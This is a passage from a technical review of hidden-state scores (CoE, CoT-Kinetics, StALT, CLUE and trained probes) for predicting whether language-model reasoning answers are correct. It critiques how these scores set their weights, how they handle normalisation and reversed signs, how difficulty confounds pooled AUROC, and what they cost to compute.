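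Subtracting entropy lowers the AUROC by four or five points when the score contains only one of the movement terms, but raises it by one point when the score contains both. The fixed weight γ may explain this difference. If movement and change are about equally large and rise and fall together, using both roughly doubles their combined contribution to the score. Entropy would then have about twice as much relative influence when one of them is missing, and could dominate the ranking.

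This fits the two low results, which are close to that of entropy alone, but it fits the full score less well. If the terms follow normal distributions, and movement and change vary by similar amounts, the other six AUROCs in the table imply about 71% for all three terms with the same γ, five points below the reported value. Real scores may be skewed, so this calculation cannot rule out a fixed γ. But halving entropy's relative influence does not seem enough to explain the rise from 70% to 76%.

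Bi and colleagues may also have used different weights for different combinations. They can't have used these labels to choose the best weight for each combination, because a γ near zero would have kept the combination of movement and entropy at about 74%. They could have tuned γ for the full score and then reused it, or used a different rule for each row.

Their other results also raise the question of how they set γ. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the AUROCs of CoT-Kinetics and entropy differed by at most 0.03 points for three of the four smaller models. On GSM8K, CoT-Kinetics had an AUROC five to eight points higher than entropy for the same models. This pattern could arise with a single γ if entropy varied much more, relative to movement, on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K, or it could arise if they used labels to choose γ separately for each dataset.

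Bi and colleagues do not report how they chose γ, so there is no direct evidence that they tuned it on labelled answers. If they did tune it that way, their results would not be label-free and would show how well the score works after someone has marked a sample of answers.

Bi and colleagues say that γ should bring entropy to the same magnitude as the movement terms, but matching the averages could give entropy too much influence, because a ranking depends on how much the terms vary. Suppose the movement and change terms together average 40 with a standard deviation of 2, and entropy averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Matching the averages requires a γ of 133, which makes the entropy term vary almost seven times as much as the others together. Matching the standard deviations requires a γ of 20. Both calculations need only unlabelled answers, and fixing the rule in advance would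 prevent tuning.

### The embedding layer and the final normalisation

The first and last layers matter more than the others, because CoE-R and CoT-Kinetics also use the endpoints as a divisor. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|h_L\| - \|h_0\| \le \|h_L-h_0\| \le \|h_L\| + \|h_0\|.$$

If the averaged embedding $h_0$ is much shorter than the last state $h_L$, dividing by the distance between them is almost the same as dividing by the length of $h_L$.

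That length depends on how the software reports the last hidden state. Models such as Llama and Qwen apply a final normalisation, which rescales the last hidden state to a standard size before the output head turns it into probabilities. In the widely used Transformers library, the list of hidden states for these models normally ends with the normalised vector, while all the earlier entries are unnormalised. The last step in the trajectory therefore combines the effect of a layer with a change of scale.

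The normalisation could change CoE's distance feature greatly. Suppose the averaged state starts near the origin and moves straight outwards, reaching a length of 300 after the second-to-last layer and 310 after the last. The path length equals the distance between the endpoints, so the ratio of the two is 1. If the normalisation shortens the last state to 40, the path length becomes 300 + 260 = 560 and the endpoint distance falls to 40, so the ratio rises to 14 even though the model has done the same computation.

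A trajectory of this kind travels far from its starting point and then returns towards it. Wang and colleagues found such a detour in their plots and interpreted it as part of the model's thinking path. The final normalisation might cause some or all of this detour. If so, the wider detours of correct answers could mean that their hidden states had larger norms just before that step.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bi and colleagues specify whether $h_L$ comes before or after this operation. They also do not test what happens without the embedding layer. Computing the scores with and without each endpoint would take little extra work, since the model would not have to generate anything again.

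StALT excludes the embedding layer when it measures movement across tokens, but CoE starts from that layer, so the choice of words affects the divisor for the whole trajectory.

### Very large components and small divisors

Some language models produce hidden states in which a few components are hundreds of times larger than the rest. Straight-line distance squares every component, so these few can outweigh all the others. In a vector of 4,096 numbers where one is 1,000 and the rest are 1, the large component accounts for 99.6% of the squared length.

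If only one token has such a component, it adds 10 to that component of the average in a 100-token answer, but only 1 in a 1,000-token answer. In StALT, the moves to and from this token could each be about 1,000 units long at the affected layer. If StALT gave that layer most of the weight, these moves would add about 20 to the score of a 100-token answer and 2 to that of a 1,000-token answer. The papers on CoE and CoT-Kinetics do not measure how often such components occur among the tokens they average. Repeating the calculation without the largest components would show whether the results depend on them.

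Dividing by a small endpoint distance has a similar effect on the ranking. Suppose one answer has a path length of 400 and an endpoint distance of 50, while another has 420 and 60. Their ratios are 8 and 7, so the answer with the shorter path ranks higher. If endpoint distances vary proportionally more than path lengths, the ranking will depend mainly on how close each answer's endpoints are.

Bi and colleagues divide path length by endpoint distance to make the score independent of scale. This works when all the hidden states grow or shrink by the same factor, but it doesn't show that the ratio measures reasoning better than either of its parts. Comparing the AUROCs of path length, endpoint distance and their ratio would show which is most informative, but neither paper reports all three.

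### StALT's layer weights

Furuya and Tanimura varied the temperature τ of StALT's softmax on MATH-500. A temperature near zero selects only the layer that moves the current token most, and an infinite temperature weights all layers equally. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | τ near 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 5 | τ = 10 | τ = 100 | τ infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.71% | 77.71% | 77.71% | 77.71% | 77.72% | 72.48% |
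| Qwen3-4B | 69.01% | 69.01% | 69.01% | 69.02% | 69.30% | 68.91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.16% | 74.16% | 74.16% | 74.16% | 74.20% | 67.18% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 71.73% | 71.70% | 52.26% | 44.37% | 63.19% | 63.32% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 59.83% | 59.83% | 59.83% | 59.83% | 59.83% | 55.37% |

At the default temperature, τ = 1, StALT behaves as if it used only one layer for each token. This beats an equal average of all layers by four to nine points for four of the models, but makes almost no difference for Qwen3-4B. Choosing a layer can therefore help, but the smooth weighting adds no visible benefit at this temperature.

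The sweep also roughly shows how much the scale of hidden states differs between models. At τ = 100, the softmax gives a second layer less than 1% of the leading layer's weight only if their distances differ by more than 460 units. The result for gpt-oss-20b is the same to four digits at this temperature, so the distances probably differ by at least that much for most of its tokens. For SmolLM3-3B, the AUROC already drops at τ = 5, which suggests a difference of tens of units or less.

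A temperature of 10 would therefore be harmless for four of these models and ruin the score for the fifth. SmolLM3's results are worse at intermediate temperatures than at either extreme, possibly because the weights then vary from token to token while the layers have very different distances. For example, if two layers have distances of 10 and 100 between neighbouring tokens, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 19, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 28, so the score increases by almost half although neither distance has changed. Dividing each token's distances by their average before applying the softmax would make τ easier to transfer between models.

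Knowing which layer the softmax selects would also help. If the last hidden state is taken after the final normalisation, the change of scale could make the last step the largest for nearly every token. StALT would then mostly measure how much the final vectors differ between neighbouring tokens, and the choice of layer would reflect the software rather than where the model does the most processing.

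### Reversing the weights and using directions

Furuya and Tanimura also tested a reversed version of StALT, which averages movement across layers and uses movement across tokens to set the weights. For the three Qwen3 models on MATH-500, its AUROC was 35–40%, compared with 69–78% for StALT.

They write that StALT consistently outperforms the reversed version on reasoning models. This is wrong for gpt-oss-20b, where the reversed version did better on three of the five sets of questions:

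| Questions | StALT | Reversed weighting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60% | 52% |
| GSM8K | 64% | 62% |
| GPQA Diamond | 60% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro, science and mathematics | 53% | 60% |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 56% | 64% |

The preference for movement across tokens may therefore be specific to certain models, such as the Qwen3 family on which Furuya and Tanimura developed StALT.

In another test, they replaced straight-line distance with cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. For the Qwen3 models on GSM8K, cosine similarity between neighbouring tokens had an AUROC of 16–19%. They conclude that the useful information is mainly in the size of the movement, not its direction.

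But cosine similarity falls as the angle between two vectors grows. If Furuya and Tanimura used the similarity itself as the score, an AUROC of 16–19% on GSM8K means that correct answers tended to have larger changes of direction. Reversing the score would give 81–84%, about the same as StALT. On MATH-500, the reversed score would reach 64–67%, so distance would still do better. The experiment therefore does not show that direction is uninformative, and on GSM8K it may show the opposite.

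### What a paper has to report

How researchers generate the answers can also affect a score. Within Wang and colleagues' limit of 2,048 tokens, Llama3-8B finished 93.48% of its answers to the 5,000 MATH problems. The other 326 or so were cut off, and most of those would count as wrong. A score could therefore gain some accuracy just by ranking unfinished answers low. If a tenth of the wrong answers were cut off, a score that ranked them below all the other answers and ordered the rest at random would have an AUROC of 55%.

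For someone else to reproduce a hidden-state score, a paper should give:

- the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings and token limit, and what happens to unfinished answers
- the tokens that enter the score, including whether it uses the reasoning markers and the final answer
- whether the calculation averages vectors before measuring distances or measures distances first
- the layers it uses, and whether the last state comes before or after the final normalisation
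- every divisor, including the endpoints and any small constant that prevents division by zero
- how it treats undefined terms at the start of a sum
- how it combines entropy across tokens
- the values of weights such as γ and τ, how the researchers chose them, and whether they used labels to do so
- the sign of the score, fixed before the test
- the number of right and wrong answers, with an uncertainty range for each AUROC
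- the code that produced the published numbers

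## Comparison with output probabilities and answer length

How well hidden-state scores compare with output probabilities and answer length depends heavily on the model. CoE beats entropy on chat models from 2023 and 2024 but usually loses to it on reasoning models. CoT-Kinetics beats entropy by a wide margin on school mathematics problems but only barely elsewhere. StALT beats token count mainly on Qwen3 models.

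### CoE on chat models

Wang and colleagues tested seven chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on six datasets in four subject areas. The table shows the AUROC in each area, averaged over the models.

| Subject area | CoE-R | CoE-C | Entropy | Perplexity | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 69.38% | 75.22% | 66.08% | 65.34% | 64.99% |
| Reasoning | 63.22% | 63.54% | 55.18% | 55.03% | 54.58% |
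| Knowledge | 63.70% | 63.89% | 54.85% | 54.76% | 54.49% |
| Understanding | 66.54% | 64.98% | 58.96% | 58.65% | 58.34% |

CoE-C's AUROC was 9.1 points higher than entropy's in mathematics and 6 to 9 points higher in other subject areas. AUROCs outside mathematics were modest, but CoE-C did better than entropy in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and subject area, and CoE-R did better in 23.

The averages hide some weak results. For Llama3-8B, the mathematics figure is the average of the AUROCs on GSM8K and MATH. If the reasoning figure is likewise the average of TheoremQA and CommonsenseQA, CoE-C's 60.5% on TheoremQA and 55.9% reasoning average imply about 51% on CommonsenseQA, close to chance. For Qwen2-7B, Wang and colleagues report only a slight advantage on the easier datasets (GSM8K and CommonsenseQA) and a large one on MATH and TheoremQA.

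Two of the other baselines do not use token probabilities over the whole answer. One prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true, and its average AUROC was between 47% and 52% in all four areas. The other generates five answers from slightly altered prompts and measures how similar the answers are. It reached 65.4% in mathematics, about the same as entropy. However, it compares wording, so two solutions that reach the same result by different routes look inconsistent. Counting how many of the five answers agree on the final result would probably have been a harder baseline to beat.

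The comparison does not include answer length. Furuya and Tanimura fill part of this gap, because they tested CoE, entropy and token count on two non-reasoning models. These are the AUROCs on mathematics problems:

| Model and questions | CoE-R | CoE-C | Entropy | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 73% | 72% | 55% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 75% | 73% | 62% | 53% |
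| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 68% | 64% | 57% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 56% | 59% | 63% | 67% |

CoE beat entropy in three of the four rows, which gives some independent support to its lead in mathematics. But for Llama, token count beat both CoE scores on both datasets. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the CoE scores and entropy were all within eight points of chance for both models, so CoE did not show the lead that Wang and colleagues found on knowledge questions.

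### CoE and CoT-Kinetics on reasoning models

Bi and colleagues compared the same scores on reasoning models. The next table shows each score's AUROC, averaged over the four smaller models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters).

| Questions | CoE-R | CoE-C | Entropy | CoT-Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.9% | 66.5% | 63.8% | 70.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 63.9% | 67.9% | 73.2% | 73.9% |
| TheoremQA | 51.8% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.6% |
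| MMLU-Pro | 55.9% | 57.3% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| MMLU | 61.2% | 63.7% | 72.4% | 73.8% |

CoE keeps its lead over entropy only on GSM8K. On the other four datasets, each CoE score beat entropy in just one of 16 comparisons, where both CoE scores and entropy were within one percentage point of 50%. The smallest model's results on MMLU are typical, with 58.79% for CoE-R, 66.40% for entropy and 68.14% for CoT-Kinetics.

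CoE seems to have lost its lead on MMLU because entropy improved. CoE's average is about the same for these models as for the chat models (61–64%), while entropy's rises from 55% to 72%. The two papers used different models, prompts and answer lengths, so the cause is uncertain. A long reasoning trace may give a model's uncertainty more chances to show up in its token probabilities.

CoT-Kinetics scores 7 points higher than entropy on GSM8K and 0.4 to 1.3 points higher on the other datasets. Its formula includes entropy, so it is unlikely to fall far behind entropy when the weight γ is large. Sometimes another probability measure comes closer to CoT-Kinetics than entropy does. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CommonsenseQA, CoT-Kinetics scored 77.4%, maximum probability 76.6%, and entropy 74.7%.

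On three larger models, the GSM8K lead over entropy was 9.5 points (R1-Qwen-32B), 3.6 points (QwQ-32B) and 0.8 points (R1-LLaMA-70B). Their false positive rates are multiples of 1/77, 1/47 and 1/70, so the models probably gave only 77, 47 and 70 wrong answers, respectively. If so, each AUROC has a standard error of about three points.

Results on MGSM, a multilingual test, give another reason for caution. Its English problems are a sample from GSM8K, but CoT-Kinetics led entropy by only 0.8 points on them, compared with 8.3 points on GSM8K for the same model. The model got only about 25 of the English problems wrong, which is too few to show which figure is more typical. The largest gain on MGSM was 5.9 points, reported for Chinese, but this may be the French result. The false positive rates of the random baseline imply 41 wrong answers in French and 73 in Chinese, while those of every other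 method imply the reverse.

Neither Bi and colleagues nor Furuya and Tanimura compared CoT-Kinetics with token count. On GSM8K, where CoT-Kinetics does best, it reached 62–77% for the four smaller models that Bi and colleagues tested, while token count reached 69–83% for the five reasoning models that Furuya and Tanimura tested. Because the models differ, these results don't show that token count is better, but it is the obvious next baseline to try.

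### StALT against token count

The table shows Furuya and Tanimura's AUROCs, averaged over five question sets and the models in each column. The token-count score ranks shorter answers higher.

| Score | Three Qwen3 models | SmolLM3-3B and gpt-oss-20b | Two non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| StALT | 74.2% | 61.4% | 52.4% |
| Token count | 72.7% | 70.0% | 62.2% |
| Entropy | 68.0% | 56.7% | 54.8% |
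| CoE-C | 45.9% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| CoE-R | 44.1% | 54.1% | 57.3% |

For the Qwen3 models, StALT beat token count in nine of 15 comparisons, tied in four and lost in two. Its clearest advantage was on the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, where it led by 2 to 5 points. For SmolLM3 and gpt-oss, token count won all ten comparisons. Furuya and Tanimura describe StALT as competitive with strong baselines in both groups of models. The Qwen3 results support this description, but it is generous for SmolLM3 and gpt-oss.

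Part of token count's accuracy comes from the token limit, because it automatically ranks unfinished traces near the bottom.

Token count predicts the correctness of Qwen3-4B's answers to the MATH-500 problems slightly better than StALT does, with an AUROC of 71% against 69%. Furuya and Tanimura split these answers into groups of similar length, computed StALT's AUROC within each group, and found that StALT still predicted correctness. This is good evidence that, for this model on these problems, StALT doesn't just reflect token count.

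The test cannot show the same for other models or subjects, and its length groups are wide. In a group that runs from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, right answers might still average 2,600 tokens and wrong ones 3,300, so any score that falls with length would beat chance. Computing the AUROC of token count within each group would show whether StALT exceeds it.

Some groups may also contain few wrong answers. In the same experiment, a score with an AUROC of 49% had an AUPR of 86%, which suggests that Qwen3-4B solved about 86% of the 500 problems and got about 70 wrong in each run. Most of the wrong answers are probably in the groups with longer answers. The error bars measure variation over five runs on the same problems, so they do not show how much the result would change with different problems.

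### Scores that point the wrong way

Both CoE scores can fall below chance. CoE-R scored 38.44% for Qwen1.5-7B in mathematics. For R1-LLaMA-70B on GSM8K, Bi and colleagues report 35.89% for CoE-C and 61.55% for CoE-R, so CoE-C is not always the safer choice. With about 70 wrong answers, the CoE-C result is roughly four standard errors below chance, so bad luck is unlikely to explain it.

Furuya and Tanimura found reversals far more often. Both CoE scores were below 50% in 15 of their 35 combinations of model and dataset. StALT was below 50% in two, entropy in four (by three points at most) and token count in none. These are CoE-R's AUROCs for four of the models:

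| Questions | Qwen3-8B | SmolLM3-3B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30% | 67% | 52% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond | 47% | 48% | 39% | 50% |
| MMLU-Pro, science and mathematics | 41% | 62% | 39% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 55% | 54% | 65% | 52% |

Whether a model is a reasoning model does not by itself determine the direction. On GSM8K, CoE-R has opposite directions for Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, which are both reasoning models. Its direction for Bi and colleagues' distilled reasoning models is the same as for SmolLM3-3B. The direction can also differ within a single model, as it does for gpt-oss-20b between the two halves of MMLU-Pro.

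A reversed score is worse than no score because it favors incorrect answers. For example, a system that used CoE-R to withhold Qwen3-8B's least promising GSM8K answers would tend to withhold the correct ones.

The scores alone are not enough to detect the problem. For example, a set of 1,000 answers could have the same CoE-R values whether the high-scoring half or the low-scoring half is right. Any procedure that uses only these values would therefore assign the same sign in both cases and be wrong in one.

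Extra information can determine the sign, but each source has a drawback. A developer could use the sign from another model, but this would fail between SmolLM3 and Qwen3. The developer could also choose the sign that makes the score agree with entropy or token count. This assumes that those measures correctly indicate which answers are better, and if they are that reliable, the developer might use them instead of the score.

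The dependable way to determine the sign is to mark a sample of answers. If the true AUROC is 40%, a sample of 25 right and 25 wrong answers will give the wrong sign about one time in nine. With 100 of each, the risk is below 1%. The sample has to resemble the later questions, because gpt-oss's science answers would give the wrong sign for law and history.

Researchers can make sign errors even when they have labels. For Qwen3-1.7B, Furuya and Tanimura report perplexity AUROCs of 35% on MATH-500 and 24% on GSM8K, compared with 65% and 76% for entropy. The two measures usually agree closely, so perplexity was probably scored with the wrong sign, at least for the Qwen3 models.

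### Easy questions and good answers

Because these AUROCs pool answers to different questions, a score can do well just by recognising the easy ones.

Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. A score gives every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0.

| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit |
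|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard question | Hard question | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 |

The AUROC is 0.90, but the score cannot help to choose among the ten answers to either question because they all have the same value. In general, if the model gets one question right with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, this score has an AUROC of

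$$p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2p(1-p) = p.$$

Pooling can also make a good score look bad. Suppose the right and wrong answers stay the same, but the easy question's right answers now score 0.3 and its wrong answer 0.2, while the hard question's right answer scores 0.9 and its wrong answers 0.8. The score now picks a right answer to both questions, yet the right answer scores higher in only 19 of the 100 pairs, for a pooled AUROC of 0.19. So CoE's reversed results do not prove that it would choose the worst of several attempts, because it might rank the attempts at each question correctly while giving higher values to hard questions.

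This confound affects entropy and token count too. Long answers often come from hard questions, which may explain much of token count's high AUROC. A score that has a lower AUROC than token count on answers pooled across questions could therefore still be better at choosing among attempts at the same question.

Mixing subjects adds to the problem. Bi and colleagues report one overall result for the many subjects in MMLU, so a score can perform better if it tends to be higher for subjects in which the model is strong.

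Computing AUROC separately for each question that has both right and wrong answers, and then averaging, avoids the confound. Furuya and Tanimura ran every model five times on every question, so their data allow this, but they report the average of five pooled results. Tests that choose among repeated attempts, like those in *Tracing the Traces* and in Noël's work, also avoid the confound.

### Stricter tests of output entropy

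Work on output entropy offers a useful example of how to test hidden-state scores. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measures the entropy of a model's distribution over possible answers after each reasoning step. It calls a chain of steps monotone if this entropy falls at every step. Of 221 monotone chains, 152 (68.8%) ended in the right answer, compared with 63.0% of all chains.

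In the paper's length baseline, preferring shorter chains gave an accuracy of 65.6%, which would be 145 right answers out of the same number of chains. Monotonicity therefore gave seven more right answers than length. It still predicted right answers after the analysis adjusted for chain length, question length and agreement among three sampled answers, which stand in for difficulty. The odds of a right answer were then about 2.4 times as high for monotone chains. These adjustments cannot remove every difference in difficulty, but the papers that proposed CoE and CoT-Kinetics did not test those scores even this thoroughly.

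*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) repeated the work as a preregistered study, with its predictions and analysis fixed in advance. The link between the shape of the entropy trajectory and correctness held on three standard chat models and two complete test sets. But a simpler measure, the entropy at the final step, ranked answers more accurately than the monotone label in all eight test settings. In seven of the eight, it also ranked them more accurately than a count of the steps where entropy rose.

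The shape of the trajectory was informative mostly because of where it ended, and the same could be true of hidden states. A trajectory score should therefore outperform both the simplest measurement at the end of the trace, such as the entropy of the last few tokens, and an average over the whole trace.

In the reproduction, about a third of the chains on hard problems hit a token limit close to the original study's. Raising the limit reduced the share from 36.0% to 3.2% in one set of chains. Truncation did not explain the difference under investigation, but a trajectory score does not show whether a chain was cut off.

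Most retests of the hidden-state scores so far come from groups that proposed a rival score. Bi and colleagues used CoE as a baseline for CoT-Kinetics, and Furuya and Tanimura used it as a baseline for StALT. Jiang and colleagues used CoT-Kinetics as a baseline. These results are valuable, but researchers usually put more effort into their own method than into a baseline. A preregistered test by a group with no score of its own would be stronger evidence.

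### Computing cost

Wang and colleagues timed both kinds of measure on GSM8K with Llama3-8B. CoE took about a millisecond per answer, while the output-probability measures took 10.32 seconds, almost as long as the 12.59 seconds for generating the answer. They argue that the probability measures are slow because they require an exponential for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

Much of the gap in these timings probably comes from the software. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so computing the output probabilities for a 300-token answer takes about 38 million exponentials. A graphics processor can compute these in a fraction of a second, and a serving program that samples its tokens already computes most of them. Sampling several answers does add substantial computation, however, because each extra answer takes roughly as much as the first.

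The millisecond figure for CoE covers only the final arithmetic on one averaged vector per layer. The program must first extract the hidden states and average them over the tokens. This takes little extra computation if it happens while the model writes, but standard serving software may not make the states available. Furuya and Tanimura generated their text with vLLM, a program designed for fast generation, then ran the finished traces through the model again in another program to get the hidden states. A second pass can process many tokens at once, so it takes less time than writing them, but it repeats most of the computation.

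Storing the hidden states of a long trace takes a lot of memory. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the states for a trace of 16,384 tokens take up about 5 gigabytes at two bytes per number. StALT can avoid this by keeping only the previous token's states and a running total. CoT-Kinetics needs the output entropy as well as the hidden states, so it uses more computing resources than entropy alone.

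*Beyond Speedup* (2026) proposes computing CoE from the key-value cache, which already stores vectors so that models don't have to reprocess earlier tokens. This could save the extra storage, but the cached vectors are not hidden states. Each layer produces them with its own matrices, so distances between layers may mean something different. The paper also changes CoE-C by putting distance on one axis and angle on the other. Its score rises when all the angles increase by the same amount, while the original score would stay the same. This version would need its own comparison with entropy and length.

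Lack of access limits the use of hidden-state scores more than speed does. CoE, CoT-Kinetics and StALT need a model's hidden states, which providers of closed models do not normally release. Wang and colleagues name GPT-4 as a model on which CoE cannot run. Token count can be used without hidden states, and providers that charge by the token usually report it.

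## Comparison with methods that learn from labelled answers

CoE, CoT-Kinetics and StALT use labels, if at all, only to set a sign, a weight or a threshold. Other methods use labelled answers to learn which hidden-state patterns go with right and wrong answers. On GSM8K and MATH, trained probes reach AUROCs of 82–88% with 8-billion-parameter Llama-based models, while published CoE results for such models range from 56% to 75%. None of the papers reporting these figures tested both kinds of method on the same answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

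### CLUE: the nearer of two averages

CLUE makes the simplest use of labels. Liang and colleagues take the hidden states of only two tokens, the marker that opens the reasoning and the marker that closes it. The method has four steps:

1. For each labelled trace, subtract the opening marker's hidden state from the closing marker's at every layer.
2. Average these differences over the traces with right answers, and separately over those with wrong answers.
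3. For a new trace, compute the same differences and measure how far they are from each average.
4. Label the trace right or wrong according to the nearer average.

With $\delta^l$ for the difference at layer l and $V^l$ for one of the averages at that layer, the distance is

$$d(\delta,V) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|\delta^l - V^l\|.$$

Liang and colleagues choose among several answers using only the distance to the success average, so the choice can contradict the yes-or-no decision. Suppose a model has one layer and two-dimensional states, with a success average of (4, 1) and a failure average of (1, 1).

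| Trace | Difference | Distance to success | Distance to failure | Decision | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 1) | 3 | 6 | right | second |
| B | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | wrong | first |

Trace A is much closer to the typical success than to the typical failure, but it is still far from the typical success, so it ranks below a trace that CLUE rejects. Ranking traces by the difference between these two distances would avoid this without extra labels.

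The opening marker comes before any reasoning, so its hidden state depends only on the prompt and is the same for every attempt at a question. CLUE does not use the hidden states between the opening and closing markers, so it can tell these attempts apart only by the hidden state at the closing marker.

The algorithm doesn't specify what to do with a trace that reaches the token limit without a closing marker. If the code used the last written token instead, CLUE might identify unfinished traces just because that token is an ordinary word.

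### Why CLUE is training-free but supervised

For a model with 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, the two averages contain about 200,000 numbers, and all of them come from labelled traces. Averaging finds them without any training, but the result is still a classifier. With a single layer, it is even a linear one, because

$$\|\delta-V_{\text{wrong}}\|^2-\|\delta-V_{\text{right}}\|^2 = 2\,(V_{\text{right}}-V_{\text{wrong}})\cdot\delta + \text{constant}.$$

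The success average is nearer when this expression is positive, so CLUE compares a weighted sum of the components of δ with a cut-off, as a linear probe does. With several layers, the rule is not exactly linear because CLUE averages distances, not their squares. A trained probe can learn to ignore directions in which hidden states vary for unrelated reasons, while CLUE's distance counts every direction equally.

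Layers with long vectors can dominate the distance, because CLUE doesn't rescale the layers before averaging. Liang and colleagues found that the gap between the two averages grows with depth and interpreted this as a stronger signal of correctness. Hidden states often get longer in later layers, which would widen the gap anyway. Liang and colleagues' two-dimensional plots show clearer clusters in the last layers, but dividing the gap at each layer by the spread of the traces would be a better test.

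The labelled traces were solutions to AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and the harder MATH problems. Each tested model wrote 32 solutions per problem, a program compared the final answers with the known ones, and Liang and colleagues drew 10,000 right and 10,000 wrong traces at random. The right traces come more often from easy problems than the wrong ones do, so the averages may partly reflect difficulty. Drawing equal numbers of right and wrong traces from each problem would prevent this.

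### How well CLUE classifies and chooses

Liang and colleagues tested the yes-or-no decision on 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is a weak judge by current standards, to assess the text after the reasoning.

| Model and test | Always the more common label | GPT-4o | CLUE | CLUE, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
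| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 58.6% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 59.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 80.1% | 81.1% | 70.4% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 73.0% | 77.7% | 75.4% |

The last column averages the share of right answers that CLUE accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, so always giving the same label would score 50%. CLUE is clearly informative for both models, but for Polaris its accuracy is only two percentage points higher than accepting every answer would give. On AIME 2024, GPT-4o's average for Polaris, calculated the same way, is 73.7%, which is higher than CLUE's.

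Choosing among attempts at the same question is a stricter test, because difficulty cannot help. The next table also includes the GPQA science questions.

| Model and test | Random attempt | Vote of all 64 | CLUE's first choice | Vote of CLUE's top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 45.0% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 44.4% |
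| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2% | 56.6% | 52.5% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 87.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 75.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9% | 61.1% | 56.6% | 62.6% |

CLUE's first choice beat a random attempt in eight of nine cases, so the closing marker's hidden state contains information about the individual attempt. Voting among the top 16 was never worse than voting among all 64. The largest gain, from 56.7% to 70.0%, is an increase from 17 to 21 problems, and the other AIME gains are at most two problems. Liang and colleagues don't compare CLUE with a vote among the 16 shortest traces, which would show how much of the gain could come from selecting by length.

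The results outside mathematics are weaker. On GPQA, using averages from mathematics problems, CLUE's first choice among Polaris's attempts was right less often than a randomly chosen attempt. Liang and colleagues also built new averages from WebInstruct, a collection of questions on subjects such as physics, law and finance. On this collection, CLUE correctly judged whether Nemotron's answers were right or wrong 60.4% of the time. They list two groups of 1,263 and 2,737 answers for this model. If these are the right and wrong answers in the test, in either order, always giving the more common label would be correct 68.4% of the time.

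Liang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, separates successes from failures better than training on worked solutions. As evidence, they had one model read and rank another's AIME 2024 traces. Using Nemotron's hidden states to rank the traces of a DeepSeek model trained on worked solutions gave 80.0% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for majority voting. The difference is one problem, so the conclusion needs a much larger test.

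*Your Reasoning Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Liang, Li and colleagues, version published at the ACL conference in July 2026) presents CLUE as a verifier for tasks where success can be checked reliably. Such checks make it easy to obtain the 20,000 labels that CLUE uses.

### A probe for intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it and try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, 2025) trained a probe to judge whether each of these intermediate answers was correct. They split a trace into chunks wherever words such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, then extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the known solution.

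The probe takes a single vector, the last layer's hidden state at the end of the chunk, and outputs a probability that the intermediate answer is right. Zhang and colleagues tried small two-layer networks and linear classifiers, and the linear ones were often good enough. They limited each training set to 1,000 problems, which still gave thousands of labelled chunks.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 82% on GSM8K, 84% on MATH and 67% on KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The predicted probabilities of being right were also well calibrated on MATH, differing from the actual share of right answers by about three percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.03).

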